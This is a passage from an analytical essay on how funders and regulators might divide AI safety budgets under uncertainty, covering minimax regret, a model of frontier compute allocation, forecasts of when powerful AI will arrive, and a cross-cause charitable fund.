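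Considering more beliefs can't by itself add investments to the core, only remove them, so solar must have entered for another reason, such as the switch from a fixed temperature target to a carbon tax or the inclusion of climate damages. 37 portfolios remained with a tax of $50 a tonne, and 56 remained with no climate policy. Kanyako and colleagues explain that weaker policies allow more warming, so disagreements about the damage from warming matter more.

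An investment can be robust across every expert team's beliefs and still be a mistake, because comparing those beliefs won't reveal an error that all the teams share. Trancik, Baker and colleagues (2025) note in *Informed investments in clean energy technologies*, a perspective article in *Nature Energy*, that past forecasts underestimated renewable energy and overestimated nuclear power. In the first comparisons between methods, forecasts based on historical data were more accurate than those based on expert elicitation. One possible reason is that experts see the obstacles in their field more easily than they imagine many small improvements adding up. Trancik and colleagues recommend fitting forecasting models to earlier data and checking them against what happened later.

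They present Robust Portfolio Decision Analysis and RAND's robust decision making as ways to work with officials who disagree, and they favour models simple enough for those officials to use themselves. When nobody can make a reliable quantitative forecast, they say, full diversification across all available technologies is often appropriate until more information arrives. They offer this as practical advice and do not derive it from a decision rule. The advice is easier to follow in energy, where the main technologies are well known, than in AI safety, where researchers still disagree about which options to include.

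### What surveys of AI safety priorities measure

Trancik and colleagues think their framework might be useful in other fields. An AI safety funder copying the energy studies would need estimates of what each research programme could achieve at several levels of funding, and of how much those achievements would reduce risk. No expert elicitation in AI safety links spending to risk in comparable depth, but recent surveys provide some of the information needed.

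The closest is *Expert Survey*, published in 2025 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It asked 53 specialists to rate subsets of 105 research areas on importance and tractability, and ranked the areas by the product of the two. The most promising included early warning and monitoring of AI risks, tests for dangerous capabilities and oversight of AI agents. Its definitions of importance and tractability are meant to capture how much $10 million would reduce severe harms.

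That is closer to the funder's question than a general list of worries, but it covers only one amount of money, so a funder can't tell whether the next $10 million would achieve nearly as much as the first. The survey also points out that asking for usable results within two years puts slower research at a disadvantage. A funder who expects powerful AI much later than that should correct for this before using the ranking.

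A high average rating also doesn't mean that an area is robust. Monitoring might rank highly because it helps under most threat models, or because many respondents share the same one. A funder would need ratings broken down by respondents' threat models to tell which. It would also need ratings for combinations of areas, since two highly rated areas may address much the same problem.

MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* shows experts' estimates of the likelihood and severity of 24 AI risks, both as things stand and with mitigation. These correspond roughly to the probability and the stakes in the marginal-return condition given earlier. They don't include the remaining factor, how much one more dollar of research would help.

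*Introducing AI Security Priorities*, from the AI security company Irregular, lists the most important priorities separately from the most cost-effective ones. The most cost-effective are shared tools and practices, such as assessment protocols. The most important tend to need large institutions, government action or deep technical research, and many are also among the hardest to carry out. A funder that used the importance list to decide where money would do the most good could end up backing work that it can't usefully advance.

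### Belief dominance without a model of AI risk

A funder could obtain part of the missing information by asking experts. Energy experts estimated quantities that someone can later measure, such as the cost of a kilowatt-hour in 2030. Safety researchers could likewise estimate how often a method would catch deliberately planted deception in a test model after $5 million of work, and after $50 million. Baker and colleagues suggested in 2015 that funders elicit estimates more carefully for the technologies where decision rules differ most in their recommendations, and a safety funder could choose its questions in the same way. But AI safety has no equivalent of GCAM to translate a better detection rate into a lower chance of catastrophe, and the advisers might disagree about that step more than about the research.

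Belief dominance can work with less information than the energy researchers had. It only requires knowing which of two portfolios is better under each set of beliefs, so advisers could rank the portfolios without estimating the risk numerically. Averaging beliefs and minimax regret both need numbers on a common scale. A foundation could list 20 ways to divide its budget and ask one adviser for each serious threat model to rank them. It would then drop any division that every adviser ranked below the same alternative.

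The result would depend heavily on how much the advisers disagreed. With only programmes A and B and linear returns, the test removes nothing if one adviser puts the probability of misalignment above one-third and another puts it below. The test would be more useful for a budget with many small grants, some of which help against several threats. If the advisers disagreed too much for any grant to be in the core, the funder could still use the method to reject grants like D, which appear in none of the remaining portfolios.

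## Committing compute to AI safety research before knowing how well it works

AI safety funders lack a model that links research to the chance of catastrophe. In the preprint *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, builds one from assumptions. Gan uses it to ask how much computing power a leading AI company should commit to safety research before anyone knows how productive that research is, and answers with minimax regret, the rule Manski used to divide patients. Companies have already had to make such commitments. In 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent systems.

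### Three uses for a lab's compute

The model assumes that at full speed, meaning without regulation, a single lab uses 50% of its computing power, or compute, for capability research, which makes its AI models more powerful, 5% for safety research, which makes them less dangerous, and 45% to run them for customers. Safety therefore gets about 9% of the lab's research compute, whereas Anthropic estimated its own figure at about 6% for one week in 2026.

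The model covers the period from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at almost every cognitive task. The lab takes 18 months to get from the first milestone to the second at full speed, while its total compute doubles every six months.

Safety research builds up knowledge that keeps protecting later, stronger models. Half of the learning at full speed needs no dedicated compute, because the lab can learn from models it has already deployed. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute given to safety research, so doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

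The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard is the chance per month that it happens now, if it hasn't happened yet. Some of the hazard comes from having a powerful model in use, and it builds up for as long as the lab stays at that level. The rest comes from each step to a stronger model, however long the step takes. Safety knowledge reduces both in the same proportion. If *H* is the hazard added up over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is

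*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*).

At full speed *P* is 75%, so *H* is about 1.39. Gan takes the 75% and the 18 months from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. The forecasters offered the figures only as an example and said they were highly uncertain about both.

A regulator sets the three shares to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible, within two limits. Customers can lose no more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. No capability milestone can be delayed by more than 12 months, because a longer delay might let a foreign rival catch up. Only the limit on services affects the results below.

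Extra compute for safety can come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers causes no delay, while taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level but also lengthens the exposure at each level and postpones the finished system. How much is lost by postponing it depends on how the compute used for capability research is reused once that research ends. In Gan's main case, customers can use all of it immediately, so they benefit greatly from finishing on time and lose less if the extra safety compute comes from cutting their services beforehand.

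### Thirteen ways safety research might work

The regulator has to choose constant shares before learning which of 13 "technologies" is real. Each technology is one possible way for safety research to work, so each is a scenario. Regret is the number of percentage points by which the probability of catastrophe exceeds the lowest that any shares meeting both limits could give under the same technology. The regulator applies minimax regret only to shares that meet both limits under all 13 technologies. Gan tries every combination in steps of half a percentage point, with research between 2% and 50%, safety between 5% and 70%, and at least 1% for customers. That makes 11,804 possible rules, each tested under all 13 technologies.

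In the main case the chosen rule gives 50% of compute to capability research, 14.5% to safety and 35.5% to customers.

| How safety research works | Catastrophe at full speed | Catastrophe under the rule | Regret (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.00% | 58.05% | 0.00 |
| A quarter as productive | 97.92% | 96.75% | 0.00 |
| Half as productive | 93.54% | 88.38% | 0.00 |
| 1.5 times as productive | 51.11% | 30.71% | 0.00 |
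| Productivity triples as AI advances | 77.93% | 62.49% | 0.00 |
| Early knowledge loses half its value by the end | 87.37% | 77.08% | 0.00 |
| Learning also grows with the lab's total compute | 59.22% | 35.23% | 0.00 |
| A quarter of the danger from the final model continues | 95.60% | 84.68% | 0.00 |
| All of the danger from the final model continues | 99.98% | 99.25% | 0.00 |
| Half as productive, rising, and knowledge loses value | 96.71% | 94.46% | 0.00 |
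| Safety work also advances capabilities (spillover) | 75.00% | 58.68% | 5.44 |
| Spillover, and learning grows with total compute | 59.22% | 36.18% | 5.90 |
| Spillover, low productivity, and knowledge loses value | 98.64% | 98.06% | 0.24 |

Regret reaches a maximum of 5.90 percentage points under the three technologies with spillover. Under the other ten, it rounds to 0.00, although the probability of catastrophe ranges from 31% to over 99%.

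### When all the decision rules agree

Zero regret means that no other rule on Gan's list within the budget would have done better under that technology. If one option does at least as well as every other in every scenario, it has the highest expected value whatever the probabilities of the scenarios. Its largest regret is zero, and its worst result is at least as good as any other option's, so it is also an optimal choice under minimax regret and maximin. It also meets any satisficing threshold that some other option meets, although a satisficer might choose another option that meets the threshold.

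A regulator who was sure that safety work had no spillover could therefore use the 14.5% rule without deciding how likely each of the ten technologies is or which decision rule to follow.

In the running example, by contrast, the decision rules give different answers because the ranking of the two programmes changes between scenarios. If the funder knew that misalignment was the danger, and was unsure only whether alignment research was ahead by 2 or by 14, every rule that picks the best-scoring option would give alignment research the whole budget. Similarly, Gan's ten technologies mostly change how much safety research achieves without changing which rule is best.

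Some of this agreement is built into the model. Without spillover, if capability research keeps the same share, more safety compute always reduces the hazard, so the regulator chooses as much as the limit on services allows. That is 14.77% of compute, or 14.5% after rounding down because Gan uses half-point steps. The technologies could still have led to different choices about whether to cut capability research as well, but in the main case they don't.

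They disagree slightly if customers can't use any of the freed compute. Delay then hurts customers less, and the chosen rule cuts capability research to 41% and gives safety 14%. The largest regret without spillover is 0.15 points, and it never exceeds 0.28 points across all the budgets Gan considers. Rounding the safety share down to 14.5% does more harm than that, raising the baseline probability of catastrophe by 0.37 points.

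Doing most of the extra safety research early would help the lab far more than knowing which of the ten technologies was real. Early on, there are fewer customer services to give up and nearly all the danger is still ahead, so this change would cut the baseline probability of catastrophe from about 58% to 51% at the same cost.

Uncertainty about productivity matters much more if the regulator has promised a particular level of safety. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a regulator who promises both a cap on the monthly hazard and a limit on delay. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the cap. Reducing it to the cap would take at least 17.2 months, even if the lab spent all its compute on safety research, and development is allowed to last at most 30 months. So if safety research is less than about 57% as productive as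 Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

If safety research is half as productive as assumed, the minimax-regret rule stays the same, but a regulator who has made these promises will have to break one of them. The cap works like a satisficing threshold. Gan points out that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard, so a regulator would have little basis for making such a promise.

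### Safety research that also advances capabilities

In the three spillover technologies, a unit of safety compute is assumed to advance capabilities as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research would. The AI Futures Project uses the same ratio when it supposes that a lab spending 25% of its compute on safety gets as much extra capability as it would from spending another 5% on capability research.

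Spillover brings the danger forward, but this effect is small here. Under the chosen rule, it raises the baseline probability of catastrophe by only 0.63 points. The regret of 5.44 points comes mostly from a missed opportunity to commit more compute to safety research. By Gan's formulas, spillover finishes the system about six days early, and this, together with the earlier improvements in quality, gives customers back roughly a third of the services they gave up. A regulator who had known this could have committed more compute, but one who must keep within the limit under every technology can't rely on recovering those services.

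A regulator who maximised expected value under the same restriction would probably choose the same rule. If a slightly different rule that stayed within the limit on services in every case did better in the worst spillover case, it would have been the minimax-regret choice. The 5.90 points therefore measure the loss from not knowing about the spillover, and only a regulator willing to risk exceeding the limit would need to consider how likely spillover is.

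A charitable foundation gets no such saving. If its grants speed up capabilities, AI companies and their customers may benefit, but the foundation's budget doesn't grow. For the foundation, spillover would mainly be a harm, so Gan's result isn't a reason for it to spend more on research with spillover.

Gan calculates that a perfect test for spillover would reduce the worst regret from 5.90 points to zero, while a perfect test for weak productivity wouldn't reduce it at all. Gan assumes both tests are free, so the calculation doesn't show that measuring productivity is generally a waste of money.

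No test for spillover is close to perfect. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) contains a questionnaire that asks researchers how their work improves safety more than general capabilities, and how it might speed up those capabilities. The answers depend on the researchers' own judgement. *Safetywashing* (2024) reports a more objective check, which compared dozens of models on safety benchmarks and general tests. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability, so those benchmarks are poor evidence of separate progress on safety. But the correlation doesn't show how much a given piece of safety research speeds up capabilities, which is what Gan's fifth represents.

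*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) nevertheless proposes a fund that would pay only for projects whose measured correlation with capabilities is below a set limit. Such a fund could reject useful safety work that also advances capabilities.

The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities and doubts that a regulator could separate them, so it proposes making companies publish the results and most of the code from their required safety research. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors. The requirement could start at around 5% of compute, which would do little harm even if all of it went to capabilities. It could rise to perhaps 25% if the work proved useful for safety. Gan's comparison covers fixed rules, so it doesn't include an adaptive plan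 like this one.

### Low regret and high risk

Regret measures how much worse a rule does than the best alternative within the budget, so a rule can have zero regret and still leave people in great danger. Under the baseline technology, the chosen rule leaves a 58% probability of catastrophe. If all the danger from the final model continues, the probability is 99.25%, and regret is still zero because no other rule on the list within the budget does better.

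Gan also warns that measuring regret in hazard instead of probability could rank the rules differently, because differences in probability shrink near 100%. In one spillover case, with low productivity and knowledge that loses value, the probability of catastrophe is 98.06% under the chosen rule and 97.82% under the best one. The regret is only 0.24 percentage points, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about a ninth lower (1.94% instead of 2.18%).

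| Spillover technology | Regret in probability (points) | Regret in cumulative hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Spillover only | 5.44 | 0.12 |
| Learning grows with total compute | 5.90 | 0.09 |
| Low productivity, knowledge loses value | 0.24 | 0.12 |

The case with the largest regret when measured in probability has the smallest when measured in hazard. Switching scales would probably not change the chosen rule in the main case, because the other ten regrets are close to zero on either scale. But it might well change which uncertainty a regulator decides to investigate first.

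### What the thirteen technologies leave out

Gan's figures come from a single-author preprint and rest on assumed hazard functions. They assume that half of the hazard at full speed comes from having powerful models in use, and that three-quarters of it falls in the second half of capability development. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The AI Futures Project gave 40% as the result of a system of risk limits. Gan chose to apply it to a pause, and acknowledges that this choice makes safety research productive. Varying several other assumptions raises the largest regret without spillover to 1.13 points at most, so the finding doesn't depend on one exact set of numbers.

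Gan's list leaves out some possibilities that would change the best rule. The lowest productivity it includes for safety research is a quarter of the baseline. If productivity were only a tenth of the baseline, and customers couldn't use the freed compute, the best constant rule would leave capability research at 50% instead of cutting it to about 41%.

The assumption about how the value of customer services grows with their quantity matters even more. Gan assumes it grows with the square root. If it grew with the fourth root, the best rule in the main case would cut capability research to 38%, because each further cut in services would hurt customers more.

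The best source of extra safety compute also depends on the starting shares. Gan finds that it should come from capability research if that research starts with more than about 64% of the total, regardless of what customers can use. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, although this includes free users and some safety work. Gan concludes from those accounts that Anthropic should fund extra safety by slowing capability research. The rule with zero regret under ten technologies takes nothing from capability research, so it may be the wrong rule for a real lab.

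The model also has only one kind of safety research and one catastrophe, the loss of human control, so it can only be used to test how much to spend on that threat. A funder choosing between alignment research and misuse defence would need a model with at least two kinds of research, each more productive under a different threat. The best option would then depend on the scenario, and the funder would again have to choose between decision rules. Gan's 14.5% corresponds to the size of the whole budget in the running example, before the funder divides it between the two programmes.

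## Dividing AI safety work between early and late arrival of powerful AI

Unlike Gan's regulator, who knows how long development will take at full speed, safety funders don't know when powerful AI will arrive, even to within a decade. It might arrive before a student starting a doctorate this year finishes, or after that student retires. Some work is useful only if AI arrives early, or only if it arrives late, so a funder has to divide its budget over arrival dates as well as threats. It can treat each possible date as a scenario and apply the same decision rules.

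### Ord's argument for broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, an essay that the research group Forethought published in March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that most people should spread their probability for when powerful AI will arrive over a wide range of dates, rather than favour short or long "timelines", as forecasters call these estimates. His main reason is that well-informed people still disagree. Anyone who is confident of a narrow range has to assume that nearly all the experts outside it are wrong, although in a disagreement between equals the other side is right about half the time.

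Forecasters are also less sure than the debate suggests. Ord looks at leading estimates that the research group Epoch AI summarised in 2023, and every one has an 80% interval (a range with an 80% chance of containing the date) at least 50 years wide. His own median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He is forecasting when AI will be able to take over the world if misaligned and will be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this milestone because many plans need to produce results before it.

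Ord's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who is known for expecting powerful AI soon. In the forecast that Ord used, the most likely year for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but the chance of it arriving by then was only 27%. The median was 2030, and there was a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ord divides the forecast by US presidential term, with 28% for the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. Someone who planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would be unprepared for the other 65% of the probability.

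Ord warns officials against two mistakes when experts disagree about when powerful AI will arrive. The first is to pick whichever date is most convenient, like a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and plans as if it won't. The second is to wait for the experts to agree, which they probably won't do until powerful AI has almost arrived and only the crudest responses are left.

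### How the forecasts have moved

The forecast that Ord used is already out of date. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

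The biggest change in forecasts came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. In Ord's example, Kokotajlo gave nearly the same milestone a 28% chance of arriving by January 2029.

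Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, which measures AI abilities, that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of this much acceleration by November. They published quickly and acknowledge that the modelling may contain errors. A forecast that changed this much in three months could change again, in either direction, before most grants produce anything.

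Other observers are slower to update. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than popular extrapolations predict. METR's estimate is about Anthropic, but Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't released data of the same detail. Both findings could therefore be correct for the companies they describe.

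Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it has no fallback in case AI takes longer. Expert opinion also changed direction earlier in the year. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that experts' timelines started shortening again before he published a video he had recorded on why they had lengthened.

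The November figures assume no deliberate slowdown, so a funder needs to adjust them for the chance of one. A funder who accepts a 50% chance of arrival before 2028 on that assumption, but sees a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, would plan with a probability of about 38%.

### The case for extra weight on early arrival

The division depends on leverage as well as probability. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) defines leverage as a strategy's expected impact if AI arrives at a given date. In the marginal-return condition given earlier, leverage replaces both the stakes and the marginal return.

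If AI arrives early, governments and companies will have had little time to prepare and the risk of a takeover will probably be higher. Few people will have worked on the problem, so each can make more difference. *Timelines to what* adds that the work may be easier once the risks are immediate and concrete. Even if a master's degree would make someone 40% more effective in any given year, they might still reduce risk more by skipping it and working on early arrival now.

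*Timelines to what* uses a leverage of 3 for arrival before 2029, 1 for 2029 to 2036 and 1/3 after that. The numbers come from answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2024, and the essay says they could be completely wrong. But they show how large an advantage some people in the field have in mind.

In a rough note, Forethought accepts that early arrival is more neglected and more dangerous, but gives reasons that favor work on later arrival. The effective altruism community, which supports much of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year. Ten more years at those rates would multiply its resources by 2.6 to 9.3, and its researchers would understand the problem better by then. Preventing a takeover is also worth more if the world that follows is better. Forethought estimates that the future would be 30–50% more valuable if AI companies fully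 automated their research by 2035 than if they did so by 2027, mainly because a very early arrival makes an extreme concentration of power more likely. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as reducing it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

The note reaches different conclusions for people and for money. Efforts against takeover probably have the most leverage if AI arrives in 2 to 10 years. Researchers who can start at once have the most influence at the short end of that range, but money has the most at the long end, because new projects can't absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. A foundation that takes its leverage estimates from researchers may therefore be overrating early arrival. (For work on other problems, such as preventing a small group from seizing power with the help of AI, Forethought thinks leverage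 is probably highest if AI is more than ten years away.)

### Work that grows slowly

Ord adds that some work achieves little in three years but a great deal in fifteen. In 2009 he and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have since joined. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Training students and doing foundational research can have similar long-run effects.

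The risk is that AI arrives first. A book needs about five years to have much influence, from planning to some time after publication, and Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. A book therefore keeps 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have. More generally, if *q* is the chance that AI arrives before a project pays off, the project has to be

1/(1 − *q*)

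times as valuable as an alternative that pays off immediately. At Ord's 20%, that is only 1.25 times. Under the Kokotajlo forecast that he used, with its median in 2030, it is more than twice. A funder persuaded by the fastest November forecasts might put *q* at 80%, and would then need a project five times as valuable.

Ord guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off should stick with it about half the time, since a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. His examples of slow projects all succeeded, so they probably make such projects look better than they are. A funder choosing among new organisations has to include the ones that never grow when estimating the average return.

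Late arrival also changes which work is useful. Ord suggests that by 2035 different companies may lead the field, China may have caught up in making chips, and high unemployment may have changed what voters want from AI policy. He therefore recommends making fewer plans that depend on today's politics. He also warns safety advocates against statements that would discredit them if powerful AI arrived late.

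Work aimed at early arrival often remains useful if AI comes late. Forethought points out that this work builds a research community, which can then turn to other problems. Work aimed at late arrival is less often useful if AI comes early. For example, a half-finished doctorate would be little help in 2027. But some preparation for late arrival has to begin now, because a field that needs fifteen years to grow would be too late if it started in 2035.

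### Four periods, four programmes

Suppose a funder uses the four periods and probabilities from Ord's essay and can fund one programme aimed at each period. A programme helps only if AI arrives in its period. Its leverage is the payoff if it gets the whole budget and AI arrives then. The illustrative leverage values are 3, 2, 1 and 1. The table shows the rounded share of the budget each programme would get under different rules.

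| | Current term | Next term | Term after that | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 28% | 35% | 13% | 24% |
| Leverage | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Plan for the likeliest period | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Expected value, linear returns | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Expected value, square-root returns | 56% | 39% | 1% | 5% |
| Expected value, logarithmic returns | 44% | 37% | 7% | 13% |
| Minimax regret, linear returns | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
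| Minimax regret, logarithmic returns | 47% | 32% | 10% | 10% |
| Maximin, linear returns | 12% | 18% | 35% | 35% |

Multiplying each period's probability by its leverage gives 0.84 for the current term, 0.70 for the next, 0.13 for the one after and 0.24 for later. If returns are linear, a funder therefore maximizes expected value by spending the whole budget in the current term. Giving everything to the next term because it is the most likely period again confuses the most likely scenario with the best use of money. The current term's lead is narrow, however, and the two terms would tie if its leverage were 2.5 instead of 3.

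With logarithmic returns, the best shares are proportional to those four products. The products add up to 1.91, so the current term gets 0.84/1.91, or 44%. Every period with a nonzero probability gets some money, because with logarithmic returns the first dollar in an empty programme is worth more than any later one. With square-root returns, all four programmes also get money, but the two later ones together get only about 6%.

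Under minimax regret with linear returns, the regret in each period is its leverage multiplied by the share of the budget that went elsewhere. Giving 60% to the current term and 40% to the next makes the regret 1.2 in both:

3 × (1 − 0.6) = 2 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.2.

The other two programmes get nothing, because their regret is only 1 even with no funding, and moving money to them would raise the largest regret. Minimax regret, which people often recommend for covering every possibility, therefore leaves unfunded two periods with a combined probability of 37%, and would still do so if that probability were 90%. Maximin gives most of the money to these two periods, because their programmes achieve the least per dollar.

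Diminishing returns bring the minimax regret and expected value allocations closer together, as in the running example. With logarithmic returns, the shares they give to each period differ by at most about five percentage points.

The split depends heavily on the leverage figures. With those in *Timelines to what*, whose boundaries almost coincide with the presidential terms, expected value with logarithmic returns gives the four periods 60%, 25%, 9% and 6% of the budget. If money has more leverage in the next term than in this one, as Forethought's argument suggests it might, the first two leverage figures in the example could swap. The shares would then be 28%, 53%, 7% and 12%, and with linear returns the next term would get everything. If the first two figures stayed as they were but slow-growing work raised the last period's leverage above 3.5, the whole budget would go to that period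 under linear returns, even though AI has only a 24% chance of arriving that late.

The November forecasts can be just as important. Suppose the funder raises the probability for the current term to 60% and reduces the other probabilities in proportion. With logarithmic returns, the current term's share rises from 44% to 75%. Under minimax regret with linear returns, the share stays at 60% because that rule does not use the probabilities.

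Dates also differ from threats because the funder will eventually learn whether an early scenario came true. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by January 2029, the probabilities in the table become 49% for the next term, 18% for the one after and 33% for later. Money meant for those periods can earn interest until then, but some work needs many years to grow. The funder should therefore start that work now and keep most of the remaining late-arrival money in reserve.

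### Hedging against early arrival or betting on it

Ord wants governments, universities and civil society to hedge more against early arrival, meaning they should give it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify. He thinks people who already work on AI safety are hedging strongly and may even be betting on early arrival. He isn't sure, because the field's whole portfolio is hard to see, but he hears many more appeals for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones.

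The example gives a rough way to tell hedging from betting. With logarithmic returns, spending 44% on a period with a 28% probability is hedging in Ord's sense, and expected value justifies it because early work has more leverage. To justify spending 90% on the current term, early work would need a leverage of about 34, or about 9 if the period's probability were 60%. The leverage is only 3 in both the example and *Timelines to what*, so a field that spent 90% on the current term would be betting, unless returns diminish much more slowly than assumed.

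A funder can also divide its effort by how events might unfold, whenever powerful AI arrives. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* argues for plans that still work when some of their conditions fail. It calls Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher's report on AI governance the broadest published so far. Barnett and Scher describe four possible futures and ask how each could end well. The essay also cites Google's safety plan, which tries first to prevent a model from pursuing misaligned goals and then to limit the harm if that fails.

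Google's two defences apply in the same scenario, so the second can work if the first fails. Programmes for different arrival dates can't back each other up in this way, because powerful AI will arrive in only one of the periods. The argument for backup defences therefore supports variety within each period's programme, but it doesn't determine how to divide funding between the periods.

### The rule behind Ord's argument

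Ord describes arrival dates as deeply uncertain, but he assigns a probability to every range of dates, which makes this a decision under risk in Luce and Raiffa's classification. He accepts a one-in-five chance of "kicking myself" over wasted work, and reduces the book's expected value by a fifth to account for it. Under minimax regret, that loss would count in full, however unlikely it was.

Wide uncertainty about when powerful AI will arrive isn't enough to justify dividing funding between early and late arrival. With linear returns, a funder who considered arrival equally likely at any time this century would still put everything into the period with the most leverage. Ord's recommendation to fund work for both early and late arrival depends on returns diminishing or on people having different opportunities. He emphasises the second, saying that slow projects can be extremely valuable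 for the right people. A researcher who can test a safety method this year and a graduate student who could found a new field should probably plan for different dates, even if they agree on every probability.

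## The Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund: many worldviews, one budget

Donors who choose between AI safety and other causes may disagree about values as well as about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. They differ on how much animals matter, whether to count people who will live centuries from now, and how much risk to take with charitable money. In May 2026 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, opened the Cross-Cause Fund. It uses an explicit model of these disagreements to divide donations among eight other funds: two in global health and development, three in animal welfare and three in global catastrophic risks. The catastrophic-risk funds are Sentinel Bio, which works on biosecurity, and two run by Longview Philanthropy, one on nuclear weapons and one on AI.

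Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* pays for research, engineering, advocacy and other work on how companies develop advanced AI and how governments regulate it. In the nine months to September 2025 it raised $20 million and gave $11.1 million to 18 organisations. The Cross-Cause Fund's model treats all this work as one item, so it tests decision rules only on the choice between AI safety and other causes. Longview chooses among safety programmes.

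### How the model divides the money

The researchers first simulate what more money would achieve at each recipient fund. In the launch version, they put the results in a grid of six time periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away, and eight risk profiles. A risk profile reduces a range of possible results to one number. The neutral profile takes the expected value, while others discount the most optimistic results or give extra weight to harm. The researchers also estimate how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as each fund receives more.

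A worldview in this model is a set of moral weights, a weight for each time period, a risk profile and a discount for the effects of AI. Before the AI discount, a fund's score for one kind of benefit is

moral weight × Σₜ (benefit in period *t* × weight of period *t*),

and its total score is the sum over all kinds of benefit. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* calculates an example for GiveWell, which funds global health programmes. Under one worldview, the lives it saves contribute about 12,900 to its score, and reduced disability and higher incomes bring the total to about 20,000.

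The launch version used 14 worldviews, each with a credence, or degree of belief, and the credences added up to 1. It combined the worldviews using nine aggregation methods. Each method allocated an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million, and a fund's score fell as it received money. The final split was a weighted average of the nine allocations.

The credence-weighted method divides the money among worldviews in proportion to their credences and gives each share to the fund that scores highest under that worldview. Maximising expected choiceworthiness instead averages each fund's scores over the worldviews and gives all the money to the fund with the highest average. This is expected value with moral views in place of scenarios. If certainty of misalignment and certainty of misuse were two worldviews with credences of 60% and 40%, the credence-weighted method would divide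 the running example's budget 60:40, while maximising expected choiceworthiness would give everything to alignment research.

Averaging the methods' recommendations tends to spread the money more widely. A funder with equal confidence in expected value, minimax regret and maximin would give alignment research 64% of the running example's budget, a share that none of the three recommends. Averaging can be a mistake if programmes need a minimum size, because two rules might each give the whole budget to a different laboratory, and the average would leave both too small.

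Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* advises against giving any one method more than half the credence. That makes some spreading almost inevitable when the methods favour different funds. Taking the final average is also a decision rule, so the fund has still chosen one.

### The published split and the first grants

Readers of the launch announcement said that 46% went to animal welfare, including 13% to the EA Animal Welfare Fund, and the team disputed neither figure. The remaining 54% covered global health and all three catastrophic-risk funds, so AI safety received only part of it. On its *Cross-Cause Fund* page, Rethink Priorities says it is less confident in the split among the catastrophic-risk funds than in the rest, because that split depends on how much of the extinction risk comes from AI, biology and nuclear weapons.

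In its first round, the fund paid out more than $700,000 according to the recommended split. That is less than half of one $2 million step in the model, and by Landsburg's reasoning it is too small for diminishing returns to justify splitting it. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* answers that each gift is part of the spending of a "megadonor", whose total does affect the best split. This makes sense if donors eventually supply about $200 million, or if others are already giving in the same proportions. Otherwise the fund is dividing its money as if it had already used up opportunities that are still open.

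A $200 million budget would strain some recipients. The Frontier AI Fund raised a tenth of that in its first nine months. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that its recommended grants could be several times a recipient's current budget, and it holds some money back until good opportunities appear.

### Where the spread comes from

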